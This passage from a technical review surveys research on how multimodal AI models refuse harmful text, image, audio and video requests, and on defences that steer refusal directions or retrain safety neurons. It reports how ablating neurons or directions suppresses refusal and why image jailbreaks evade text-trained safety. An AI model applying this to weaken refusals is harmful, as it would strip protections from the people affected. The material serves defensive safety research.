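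That missing test could change the conclusion. Suppose silencing the neurons found only for audio raised the attack success rate for speech by 20 points but didn't change the rate for text. Speech would then have a substantial safety mechanism of its own besides the shared one. The results on Lingua-SafetyBench don't rule this out, because the effects of silencing two groups need not add up. Each group might compensate when the other is silenced.

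The average also doesn't show whether the rise from 29.1% to 45.2% came from similar increases for every kind of input or from large increases for only some. Lingua-SafetyBench gives a separate result for text with images, but there is no equivalent figure for audio.

A more serious problem is that, during the search, the researchers added a written instruction to every harmful request, but not to the harmless inputs, saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. Neurons that respond to this text could therefore enter the text, image and audio sets, and then the intersection, without responding to harm in the image or recording. Yu and colleagues explain that they added the instruction because jailbreaks can suppress the safety response they wanted to find, and left it out of harmless inputs because it would have triggered that response there too.

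This search is a reasonable way to find neurons that help produce a refusal, and silencing them confirms that they do. The results are much weaker evidence that the model uses the same neurons to recognise harm in text, images and audio. Searching without the instruction, or giving it as speech for audio and as a picture for images, would test that better.

### A search that isolates the image

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports a search for neurons whose activity distinguished refusals from compliant answers. The researchers paired harmful and harmless images with the same neutral question, so only the image could reveal the harm. They tested each candidate neuron by replacing its activity on harmful inputs with its average on safe ones, and kept it if refusal fell more than it did for control neurons. They then silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the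 search, for up to three rounds, to find backup neurons.

Across ten vision-language models, this method found 48 to 130 safety neurons for text but at most nine for images. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 9 to 33 percentage points on data similar to that used to find them. Silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect. An analysis of whole activations showed a similar contrast, in which about five directions captured the safety signal for text but images required at least 50.

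These results seem to contradict SafeNexus, but the harmful inputs in SafeNexus always include text and an instruction to refuse, while the search in ten models isolates harm in the picture. The two findings could both be right if a model recognises visual harm through many scattered features and then refuses through a compact mechanism that it learned from text. This explanation also fits the finding that silencing the text neurons was the only intervention that consistently lowered refusal, whichever image accompanied the request.

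A developer might therefore strengthen refusal itself by adjusting a small set of neurons, but teaching the model to recognise dangerous pictures probably requires broader changes.

### Strengthening the shared neurons

Yu and colleagues built two defences that act on the shared neurons they identified. The amplifier triples the neurons' activity while the model runs and needs no training. The calibrator trains only these neurons' weights, less than 0.05% of the backbone's parameters, on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The table gives attack success rates (%) on Omni-SafetyBench with no defence, with the amplifier and with the calibrator.

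| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | VITA-1.5 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 10.0, 1.4, 0.6 | 10.4, 8.2, 3.2 |
| Text and image | 51.2, 12.2, 11.2 | 46.0, 17.0, 3.6 | 59.4, 29.4, 7.0 |
| Text and audio | 23.2, 8.0, 3.4 | 22.0, 3.2, 0.8 | 60.2, 8.2, 1.4 |
| All three | 40.0, 12.6, 3.6 | 32.6, 5.4, 1.2 | 69.4, 26.8, 6.4 |

The choice of neurons clearly matters. Training the shared neurons lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's average rate from 29.1% to 4.6%, while training an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 21.0%. Training the whole backbone lowered it to 7.3%. But the calibrator was trained on text, images and audio together, so its success doesn't show that training in one modality protects the others.

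The amplifier is more informative about how to divide a correction, because it amplifies the same neurons threefold whatever the input. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the attack success rate without the amplifier was about 60% for both prompts with images and prompts with audio. The amplifier reduced it to 29.4% for images and 8.2% for audio. The same amplification therefore protected the model less against image prompts, even though both modalities use the amplified neurons. Image prompts also remained more likely to succeed than audio prompts in Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5.

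Neither defence increased over-refusal much. On 300 harmless prompts with cues that wrongly suggested harm, refusal rates rose by at most 3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5. These prompts were all text, so the effect on harmless images and audio is unknown.

### Does the defence work on video?

Yu and colleagues also tested both defences on video, which they had not used to find the neurons or in training. On Omni-SafetyBench requests that combined text and video, Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate fell from 33.4% to 16.0% with the amplifier and 6.2% with the calibrator. VITA-1.5's fell from 27.8% to 11.4% with the amplifier and zero with the calibrator.

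The improvement was smaller on Video-SafetyBench, a test in which the typed question sounds harmless and the video supplies the harmful context. The amplifier lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 30.6% to 13.9%, and the calibrator lowered it to 16.6%. Both defences lowered VITA-1.5's rate from 33.7% to 22.7%.

This is good evidence that the defences generalise beyond the form of their training examples. It is weaker evidence that they would work on an entirely new modality, because Qwen2.5-Omni processes video frames with the same vision encoder as still images. A developer could expect a defence for images to help with video, but should still measure the remaining risk, especially when the harm is in the video rather than the question.

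### Separate processing before the modalities merge

A model can process text and images with different parts of its network and still reach the same later computation. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* using five ordinary tasks, such as counting the same objects in a picture and in a written list. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. For each task and modality, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance.

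On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers divided each circuit into three parts, one for the data (the picture or list), one for the question and one for the answer at the final position. The data parts shared almost no components. After correction for chance, the question parts overlapped by 12% and the answer parts by 38%.

The researchers then swapped parts between the text and image circuits. Swapping the parts that processed the question or the answer barely affected performance, although most of their components were different. Swapping the parts that processed the data hurt performance as much as inserting random components. The model therefore processed the picture and the list differently, then did equivalent work to answer the question.

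The number of safety neurons that text and images share is an unreliable measure of whether they share a refusal mechanism. They could share few safety neurons and still depend on equivalent refusal computations, or share many neurons that do little for safety. An edit to individual neurons might therefore fail to transfer between modalities even when a direction does, because different neurons can contribute to the same direction.

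Nikankin and colleagues also found that the activations for images became similar to those for matching text only in later layers, often too late for the rest of the model to use them. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. None of the tasks involved refusal, but the same delay could affect a safety mechanism learned from text when the input is an image.

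### Where changes to text and images take effect

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, asking models to judge whether combinations of an image and text were safe. They built pairs in which a small edit made a safe combination unsafe, changing one word in 57 pairs and part of the image in 60.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They put activations from the safe version into the unsafe one and measured how far the answer moved:

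recovery = (patched − unsafe) ÷ (safe − unsafe)

Each term is the model's probability of answering "safe". A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model answered as it would have for the safe version.

Patching worked at the changed word or part of the picture in early layers, and at the final position in later layers. The table gives the first layer at which average recovery from patching the final position exceeded 0.5.

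| Model | Layers in backbone | Changed word | Changed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

Information from words and pictures reaches the final position at nearly the same depth, which is more interesting than the fact that it gets there, since it always has to. This fits separate early processing followed by a common decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision uses the same direction for both. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed separate directions for the text edits and the picture edits and did not test one in place of the other. They also measured a yes-or-no judgement, and a model could get that right and still answer a harmful request.

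### Can the vision encoder control refusal?

Images could also affect refusal before they reach the backbone. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, steered the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B along the difference between its average activations for unsafe and safe images. They multiplied the part of each activation that already lay along this direction:

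x′ = x + α(x · r̂)r̂

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, −1 removes that part, and −2 reverses it. The table shows how often the model refused unsafe and safe inputs when the researchers steered all the image positions.

| α | Layers 7–10, unsafe and safe | Layers 18–20, unsafe and safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84%, 32% | 84%, 32% |
| 1 | 94%, 60% | 82%, 32% |
| 2 | 70%, 44% | 84%, 38% |
| 4 | 6%, 8% | 80%, 66% |
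| −2 | 82%, 30% | 82%, 26% |
| −4 | 96%, 88% | 84%, 20% |

Steering the early layers moved the refusal rate for unsafe inputs between 6% and 96%, while steering the later layers barely changed it. But safe and unsafe images were easy to separate along the direction at layer 20, so this is another case in which a signal that is easy to read has little effect on the model's behavior.

Karamat and colleagues conclude that steering the early layers can increase or decrease refusal, but the control is not very selective. Without steering, the model refused unsafe inputs 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. At α = −4 in the early layers, the gap fell to 8 points, and at α = 4 the model refused slightly more safe inputs than unsafe ones. Reversing the direction at α = −2 changed almost nothing, which suggests that the model doesn't normally depend on it for refusal. The larger changes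 may have distorted the image, and the study has no comparison with random directions of the same size.

A different kind of change to the later vision layers can also affect refusal. In a separate test, increasing all the activations in layers 18 to 22 by 15% raised refusal of unsafe inputs from 72% to 96%, but it also raised refusal of safe inputs from 26% to 91%. Changes to the vision encoder can therefore control whether the model refuses, but this doesn't mean that the encoder contains the mechanism that decides, since blurring a picture would also change the answer. Applying a correction in the encoder is risky unless the developer also tests the model on harmless images.

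### How many directions does refusal need?

The comparison between modalities would be harder to interpret if even refusals of typed requests shared no direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether they share one in two text models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones, such as a question about nuclear fusion with an instruction to refuse everything.

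For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed sets of one, two, three and five directions. They added the directions to produce refusals and ablated them to prevent refusals, counting only coherent answers as successes. In both models, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using more helped little. Different methods of computing that single direction gave different directions that worked about equally well.

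Ablating even five directions was not enough to stop refusals in general. It had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B and often made Qwen2.5-3B incoherent. Ablating the direction for harmful requests also did little to stop refusals caused by a general instruction. The finding that a few directions don't capture all refusal therefore applies mainly to refusals unrelated to safety.

Joad and colleagues reached a compatible result by breaking activations into smaller features. Different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each kind also had its own features that shaped its style. Some refusal remained after they ablated a single direction.

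Multimodal tests can mix these kinds of refusal. A model may decline a recorded request because it is dangerous or because the model can't make out the words, and a simple search for "I can't" would count both. A direction computed from this mixture might differ between text and speech even if the safety mechanism were the same. Developers should therefore separate safety refusals from other refusals before comparing directions.

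### Which hypothesis fits best?

Completely separate mechanisms are the least likely explanation for refusal across text and speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, because a text direction would then be unlikely to reproduce 99% of the speech direction's effect. Text directions also worked on images in D'Incà and colleagues' tests, but their poor selectivity makes this weaker evidence against full separation. Separate early processing of each modality doesn't imply separate refusal mechanisms, because the later computation can still be shared.

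Foo and Lee's transfer result is consistent with a shared mechanism with or without modality offsets. Ablation removes everything along the refusal axis, which in the formula s = h + b includes both the meaning of the request, h, and the modality offset, b. Two modalities would therefore both lose their refusals even if their offsets differed. Measuring an offset requires adding the refusal direction at several strengths or comparing where requests start on the axis.

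There is evidence of an offset for images. D'Incà and colleagues found that Gemma 3 puts both safe and unsafe pictures on the refusal side. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared a refusal direction derived from text alone with the average shift that images cause. Their cosine similarity was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer tested, and averaged 0.35. About a third of the shift's length therefore lies along the text direction, so adding an image can move a request along the refusal axis as well as in other directions.

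An offset is probably not the whole explanation for images. If the model recognises visual harm only through many weak features, or too late for other layers to use it, then h is smaller as well. We can add a factor k for how much of the harmful meaning reaches the refusal mechanism:

s = kh + b

In the worked example, harmful text was 3 units above harmless text. If k were 1 for text and 1/3 for images, harmful images would be only 1 unit above harmless ones, and subtracting b would not widen that gap. The developer would need to raise k for images through a better encoder or more training on images.

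The evidence therefore best supports the view that models recognize harmful content separately in each modality, then refuse through a largely shared mechanism, with an offset and perhaps a weaker signal for images. This evidence comes from only a few open models, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters. OmniSteer (2026) makes a similar assumption when it steers models along a refusal direction common to several modalities.

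A developer could test which explanation fits a new omni-model by computing one refusal direction from typed requests and adding it at increasing strengths to matched typed, spoken and pictured requests. If images need more steering before refusals start to rise, but refusals then rise as steeply as they do for text, an offset is the likely cause. If refusals rise more gradually, or the model increasingly refuses harmless images as well as harmful ones, that would suggest that too little of the images' meaning gets through.

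## Why do images and audio weaken refusals learned from text?

Images weaken refusals partly because they shift activations away from the region where text training taught the model to refuse, and partly because less of a picture's harmful meaning reaches the refusal mechanism. Researchers can undo much of the shift in open vision-language models without retraining them, and the models then refuse more harmful requests. But studies disagree about the direction of the shift, and there is little evidence about audio.

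The problem seems to begin early in training. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* (2025) reports that, across several open models, a larger gap between image and text embeddings correlates with more unsafe answers. The gap appears during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. It may not be the cause of the unsafe answers, since models with larger gaps may also differ in other ways.

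### Measuring the shift with a blank image

Adding a blank image to a typed request changes its form but not its meaning, so the resulting change in activations is a rough estimate of the modality offset. CMRM, a method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on this idea. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, write its assumption as:

h(text, image) = h*(text, image) + α · [h(text, blank) − h(text)]

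Here h is the activation at the last input token, h* is what the activation would be without the distortion, and α is the strength of the shift for a particular input. CMRM subtracts an estimate of the shift. If the true α is 1.5 and CMRM uses 1, a third of the shift remains.

Han and colleagues tested CMRM on LLaVA-1.6-7B. The attack success rate fell from 38.9% to 25.0% on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images, and from 39.1% to 32.3% on HADES, which uses images that software has made progressively more harmful. They blame the modest gains on α, which varies between inputs. However, they were comparing it with their own method and may not have tuned CMRM as carefully as its developers would.

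In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the shift earlier by adjusting how much weight the model gives each visual token.

### Taking the safety reading from a caption

Zou and colleagues estimate the shift separately for each request. Their method, ShiftDC, has the model write a caption for the image and then runs the request again with the caption in the image's place. The difference between the two activations is the shift:

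m = x_image − x_caption

They also compute a safety direction, s, by subtracting the average activation for unsafe text from the average for safe text. ShiftDC removes only the part of m that lies along s. With ŝ as s scaled to length 1:

x′ = x_image − (m · ŝ) ŝ

Taking the dot product of both sides with ŝ gives x′ · ŝ = x_caption · ŝ. The corrected activation therefore matches the caption's along the safety axis and the image's in every direction orthogonal to it. In effect, ShiftDC uses the caption to assess safety but keeps the visual detail for the answer. Because the correction differs for each input, its success doesn't prove that images shift all requests by the same amount. The correction also depends on the caption mentioning whatever makes the image dangerous.

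In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate for typographic images in MM-SafetyBench from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for the text-only versions. For generated pictures without writing, which had not raised the rate above the text-only level, it fell from 45.4% to 38.0%. The largest drop, from 62.4% to 8.5%, was on FigStep, which turns harmful instructions into typographic images. Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these rates probably include some harmless answers.

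The correction had little effect on ordinary use. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, fell from 30.5 to 30.4. Across four models, the share of harmless inputs misclassified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. By contrast, a written instruction to check the image carefully moved both safe and unsafe inputs towards the unsafe side in most layers. Like the uniform correction in the worked example, this makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

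### Images also blur the difference between safe and unsafe

Zou and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes trained on text were about 90% accurate and probes trained on inputs with images were about 65% accurate. If images only added a constant offset, both kinds of probe would work equally well. In the formula s = kh + b, images seem to reduce k, the share of the harmful meaning that gets through, as well as adding an offset b.

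This complicates another of their results. The shift pointed strongly towards "safe" for harmful requests that succeeded as jailbreaks, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but only weakly for those the model refused, with a similarity below 0.2. A caption puts the danger into words, so the difference between image and caption includes lost meaning as well as the offset:

(kh + b) − h = (k − 1)h + b

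If harmful text is at +2 and k is 1/3, this difference is −1.33 even when b is zero. The blank-image test avoids this problem because the harmful words stay in the text. The shift pointed towards "safe" in that test too, so at least part of it is a real offset.

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a text-aligned refusal direction separates harmful from harmless multimodal inputs. When the offset, which they call drift, was larger, the separation was weaker and attacks succeeded more often. When they pushed activations against the estimated drift at a fixed strength, the separation recovered and the models became safer.

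Adding the same vector to all activations can restore the separation between harmful and harmless inputs, even though it leaves the differences between those activations unchanged. This is probably because the later layers are nonlinear. An offset in one layer can put activations where the next layers respond less to harm, and removing it early lets those layers respond normally. This fits what Guo and colleagues call self-rectification, in which the corrected model recovers its ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as processing continues. Their method, ReGap, uses this recovery as a sign of how harmful the model rates each input and adjusts the correction to match.

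The offset and the weaker signal may therefore be partly the same problem. If images separate poorly, a developer could try removing the offset before paying for more training images.

### Centring on coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues estimate the offset without captions or harmful images. Their method, MARS, starts from a refusal direction computed from text. To measure how well the direction distinguishes unsafe from safe images, they define a separation score:

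Sep = average cos(x, r̂) for unsafe images − average cos(x, r̂) for safe images

The separation score was close to zero in Gemma 3 4B and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B. The researchers then ran randomly coloured images through each model, averaged the activations and subtracted this average, μ, from the activation for every real image. The coloured images have no subject, so μ should contain what images have in common and nothing about safety. Subtracting μ, called centring, raised the score across layers in all three models.

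Centring raises the separation score without recovering lost information. Suppose the first of two coordinates is the refusal axis, an unsafe image is at (5, 11), a safe one is at (3, 11), and μ is (4, 10). The images differ by 2 on the refusal axis. Their cosines with that axis are 0.41 and 0.26, so the separation score is 0.15. Centring moves them to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with cosines of 0.71 and −0.71 and a score of 1.41. They still differ by 2 on the refusal axis but are now on opposite sides of zero, which allows a simple rule for when to steer.

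Centring needs few images. D'Incà and colleagues used 128, but eight gave almost the same results in most models. The largest difference was in Molmo2 8B, which refused 63.7% of unsafe pictures with eight images and 68.1% with 128.

### When MARS steers, and how far

MARS changes an activation only if its centred version points towards refusal:

if (x − μ) · r̂ > 0, then x′ = x + ρr̂; otherwise x′ = x

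This one-sided gate does not change inputs that look safe. The step size ρ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted requests and one for refused ones. Limiting the step this way is meant to keep the activation from moving far outside the region that text examples cover.

The size of the step doesn't depend on how far past zero the input lies, so a harmless picture barely past zero can get as large a step as an obviously dangerous one. This may explain some of the remaining over-refusal, and a step that grew gradually with distance past zero might reduce it.

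D'Incà and colleagues also needed a way to choose the layer without looking at harmful images. They scored each layer on three properties of text activations:

- how similar the refusal direction is when computed from a different set of prompts;
- how accurately the nearest average classifies new prompts as safe or unsafe;
- how far safe prompts lie from the boundary between the two averages.

They put the scores on a common scale, added them, and steered at the layer with the highest total, which was between layers 22 and 26 in all five models. Steering at every layer instead reduced Gemma 3's refusals of unsafe pictures from 18.2% without steering to 0.8%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions.

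### Results on five models

The table shows how often models refused to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and how often they refused requests in Video-SafetyBench. Each cell for pictures lists the refusal rate for safe pictures first, then the rate for unsafe ones.

| Model | Pictures, no steering | Pictures, MARS | Pictures, MARS without centring | Videos, before and after MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
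| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1%, 18.2% | 1.3%, 43.3% | 4.0%, 26.4% | not tested |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1%, 0.2% | 7.3%, 68.1% | 99.2%, 97.1% | 28.8%, 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5%, 11.2% | 10.3%, 70.4% | 63.9%, 72.8% | 4.7%, 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1%, 14.2% | 2.2%, 78.5% | 14.8%, 97.9% | 28.8%, 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1%, 22.9% | 0.6%, 51.1% | 5.3%, 66.4% | 26.2%, 78.2% |

MARS used only text and coloured still images to prepare the correction, yet Qwen3-VL gained 59.4 points on video. InternVL 3.5 gained only 7.2 points on the same test, although it had one of the largest gains on pictures. A correction that works for images may therefore do little for video in the same model.

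The picture results are harder to interpret as safety gains because the models only had to write captions. HADES is a better test because it pairs harmful images with questions about how to carry out the activities shown. On HADES, MARS raised the refusal rate from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma 3 and from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL.

MARS hardly changed four of the models' accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, but it lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 50.8% to 38.2%. The 0.6% refusal rate for safe pictures does not reflect this loss, so a developer needs to test ordinary tasks as well as refusals.

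The HADES tests also show that an offset can't explain every failure. Molmo2 refused 89.4% of requests when the typed prompts were openly harmful, but only 17.2% when the researchers replaced the text with a neutral question. Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 94.7% to 62.0%. The images stayed the same, so these drops must come from moving the harmful meaning out of the text.

### Do images push towards compliance or refusal?

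Zou and colleagues' results point towards compliance and those of D'Incà and colleagues towards refusal, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL 3.5 8B |
| Typed prompt | A safe or unsafe request about the image | A request for a caption |
| Token position | Last input token | Last input token, which marks the start of the answer |
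| Direction | Unsafe text against safe text | Refused text against accepted text |
| Reference point | The same request with a caption, or without the blank image | Zero |

The token position is unlikely to matter much, because both studies used the end of the input. The reference point could explain the whole disagreement. Suppose accepted text averages +5 on the refusal axis, refused text averages +9, and the boundary is at +7. A harmful request sits at +9 with a caption and at +6 with the image, so the model answers the version with the image. It is correct to say both that the image moved the request 3 units towards compliance, measured from the caption, and that the request lies 6 units towards refusal, measured from zero.

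Gemma 3's behaviour supports this explanation. Without steering, it refused only 0.1% of safe images and 18.2% of unsafe ones. If its images lay beyond the point where it starts to refuse, it would have refused most of them. The raw position therefore doesn't establish that Gemma 3 needs a negative image correction, but it does explain why steering without centring fails. That method also measures from zero, so it can push harmless images towards refusal.

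The reference point probably isn't the only cause, because the shift that Yin and colleagues measured doesn't depend on distance from zero, and it also pointed partly towards refusal. Newer models have had different multimodal training from LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and this could have changed how images affect the refusal axis.

The difference between the two kinds of direction could also matter. An image might make a request look less harmful but make the model more inclined to decline it, for example because the model can't identify a person in the picture.

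Running the same inputs through LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B could settle this. The inputs would be matched harmful and harmless requests in four forms: text alone, text with a blank image, text with a relevant image, and text with a caption of that image. Researchers would measure each form against the midpoint between accepted and refused text, using both kinds of direction at every layer. If a blank image moves requests towards compliance in both models, the conflict comes from the reference point. If it moves them in opposite directions, the sign of the offset depends on the model. Comparing captions with relevant images would indicate how much harmful meaning each model loses when an image replaces its caption.

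D'Incà and colleagues came close to making this comparison when they applied MARS to LLaVA 1.5 13B. MARS raised the model's refusal rate on unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points, even though the model had refused only a third of the harmful text prompts used to derive the direction. This shows that MARS can help an older model, but it doesn't show which way images shift that model.

### Does the same bias make models less useful?

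Han and colleagues argue that the offset harms ordinary answers as well as refusals. They measured the shift caused by adding a blank image to 1,260 inputs from safety tests such as MM-SafetyBench and 1,260 from general tests such as MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images. The shifts in the two groups were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.6. Pushing LLaVA's activations along the main direction from either group made the model less safe and less accurate, and in some cases it answered "No" to every question.

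Random noise of the same size did much less damage, but this is a weak comparison because noise spread over thousands of dimensions barely affects any particular direction the model uses. A fairer test would be to shift activations along another direction in which they vary strongly.

Their method, TBOP, finds the directions that account for most of the shifts and removes them from the last layer's activation, just before the model chooses its first word:

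x′ = x − VVᵀx

V is a matrix whose columns are these directions, 32 by default. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, TBOP reduced the attack success rate from 38.9% to 5.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 39.1% to 5.5% on HADES. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 57.2% to 63.1%. ETA, a defence that evaluates and refines answers, did better on HADES at 3.5%, but TBOP ran about 60 times faster. These results are good for both safety and ordinary tasks, but the ordinary questions don't test whether TBOP makes the model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

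One of the researchers' tests counts against a fully shared bias. Directions estimated only from MME's ordinary questions reduced the attack success rate slightly, from 38.6% to 36.5%. Directions estimated only from MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests reduced it to 7.1% and also improved the MME score. If the bias were a single offset common to all inputs, both sets of directions would have worked about equally well.

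The number of directions supports the same conclusion. One direction would be enough to describe a constant offset, but removing 16 left an attack success rate of 12.8%, compared with 5.1% after removing 32. The shift must therefore vary between inputs in direction as well as strength.

### Subtracting an offset or removing its direction

MARS subtracts an average from the activation, while TBOP removes the activation's entire component along certain directions. This difference matters when the offset varies in strength. In the worked example, harmful text is at +2 on the refusal axis and harmless text is at −1. We now add a second coordinate that is unrelated to refusal. An image shifts both requests by (−3, 4), or by (−6, 8) if its offset is twice as strong. The table gives the requests' positions on the refusal axis after each correction.

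| Request | No correction | Subtract (−3, 4) | Remove the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual offset | −1 | +2 | +1.28 |
| Harmless, usual offset | −4 | −1 | −0.64 |
| Harmful, double offset | −4 | −1 (wrongly answered) | +1.28 |
| Harmless, double offset | −7 | −4 | −0.64 |

Han and colleagues' main argument for removing the offset's direction is that it works however strong the offset is. But removing it also reduces the distance between harmful and harmless requests from 3 to 1.92, because some of the harmful meaning lies along the same direction. In general, the distance shrinks by a share equal to the square of the cosine similarity between the offset and the refusal axis. At 0.35, the average that Yin and colleagues found, it shrinks by about 12%. At 0.7 it shrinks by about half, and if the two directions were identical, it would fall to zero. Removing 32 directions can reduce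 the distance more than removing one.

Han and colleagues' formal argument that TBOP preserves useful content assumes that none of this content lies in the directions TBOP removes. The gains on ordinary tasks suggest that relying on this assumption does little harm in the models they tested, but a developer would have to check it again for a new model.

### Setting the weights

If a model has modality offsets, a fixed rule such as "correct images twice as strongly as text" won't work. The developer has to measure the size and sign of b for each model and modality. Without centring, MARS made models refuse between 4% and 99% of safe pictures, so a setting that works for one model could make another refuse most safe pictures.

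The choice of reference image also affects the estimate. When Han and colleagues replaced the blank image with random noise, TBOP's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 5% to about 10%. A developer should try several neutral images and measure the offset on both harmful and harmless requests. If the offset differs much between the two, subtracting one average won't be enough.

The offset needs to be measured separately for audio, but it is less clear what to use as a blank input. A silent clip may miss the effect of a voice, while a recording of neutral words adds meaning. Zou, D'Incà, Han and their colleagues tested their methods on images or video but not on sound. Guo and colleagues included audio jailbreaks in their tests of ReGap, so drift correction is at least feasible for speech. A practical way to estimate the offset would be to record harmful and harmless requests in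 several voices, then subtract the activations for the transcripts from those for the recordings. Because the words are the same, this avoids most of the loss of meaning that complicates comparisons between images and captions.

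## Does safety training in one modality protect the others?

Safety training on text usually makes a model refuse harmful images and recordings more often too, because it changes the backbone that every input passes through. This protection is strongest when the user types or speaks the harmful words in full, and weaker when only a picture or a short recording reveals the harm. Training on images seems to protect text less reliably, though there is less evidence about this.

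The clearest test is to train a model in one modality and attack it in another. SafeNexus trained shared neurons but did not run this test.

### Early evidence for training on text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether safety training on text alone is enough to protect two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used unlearning, which trains a model both to refuse and to stop giving particular answers. They updated only the backbone and left the vision encoder and projector unchanged. After this training, fewer than 8% of attacks succeeded in each test, whether the attacks used text alone or text with an image.

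For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the table compares text unlearning with two kinds of training on images. The first two numeric columns give the success rates of two sets of image attacks.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on typographic images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
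| Fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Unlearning on images took more than six times as long as unlearning on text and worked less well, so Chakraborty and colleagues saw no benefit in multimodal data. But their image unlearning used only FigStep, a small set of typographic images, while their text data covered a wider range of harms. Fine-tuning on more varied images came much closer to matching text unlearning. The researchers conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than its modality. Their results support this conclusion better than they support ignoring images.

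### Unlearning in both directions

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, also trained models on images and tested them on text. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is the same one that Chakraborty and colleagues used:

L = −0.5 · CE(harmful answer) + CE(refusal) + KL(original model ‖ current model)

CE is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second makes a standard refusal more likely. The third penalises the model for answering harmless requests differently from a frozen copy of the original.

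The first term equals 0.5 · log p, which has no lower limit. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 100% to 1%. Training can therefore keep changing the model long after it has stopped giving harmful answers, which may be why unlearned models sometimes produce repetitive or broken text.

Balaji and colleagues chose three models that connect images to the backbone in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small projector to place image vectors next to text vectors in the input. InstructBLIP-7B compresses each image into 32 vectors with a component called a Q-Former. IDEFICS-9B adds attention layers throughout the backbone to bring in image information.

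For text training, the researchers used 1,500 harmful typed examples and tested the models on 500 FigStep images. For image training, they used 1,500 examples from JailbreakV and tested the models on 72 typed questions about 12 harmful subjects. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model | Text training, tested on images | Image training, tested on text |
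|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.8%, 0.4% | 36.1%, 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 12.4%, 0% | 15.3%, 2.8% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.3%, 0% | 31.9%, 9.7% |

Transfer from text to images looks stronger than the reverse, most clearly in LLaVA. The IDEFICS results are weak evidence about that direction because the model gave almost no harmful answers to the images before training. The two directions also had different tests, since FigStep uses one style of image, while the typed questions included fictional and academic framings that may be harder to refuse.

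The low attack success rates may also be too optimistic. Measured against the judgments of three human annotators, Llama Guard missed 49% of unsafe answers overall and 74% of those given after unlearning. If every answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, the rate for LLaVA is 0.9% after text training and 40.3% after image training. That measure can overstate the risk, because some of the typed questions have legitimate uses, such as one about materials for controlled demolition in mining.

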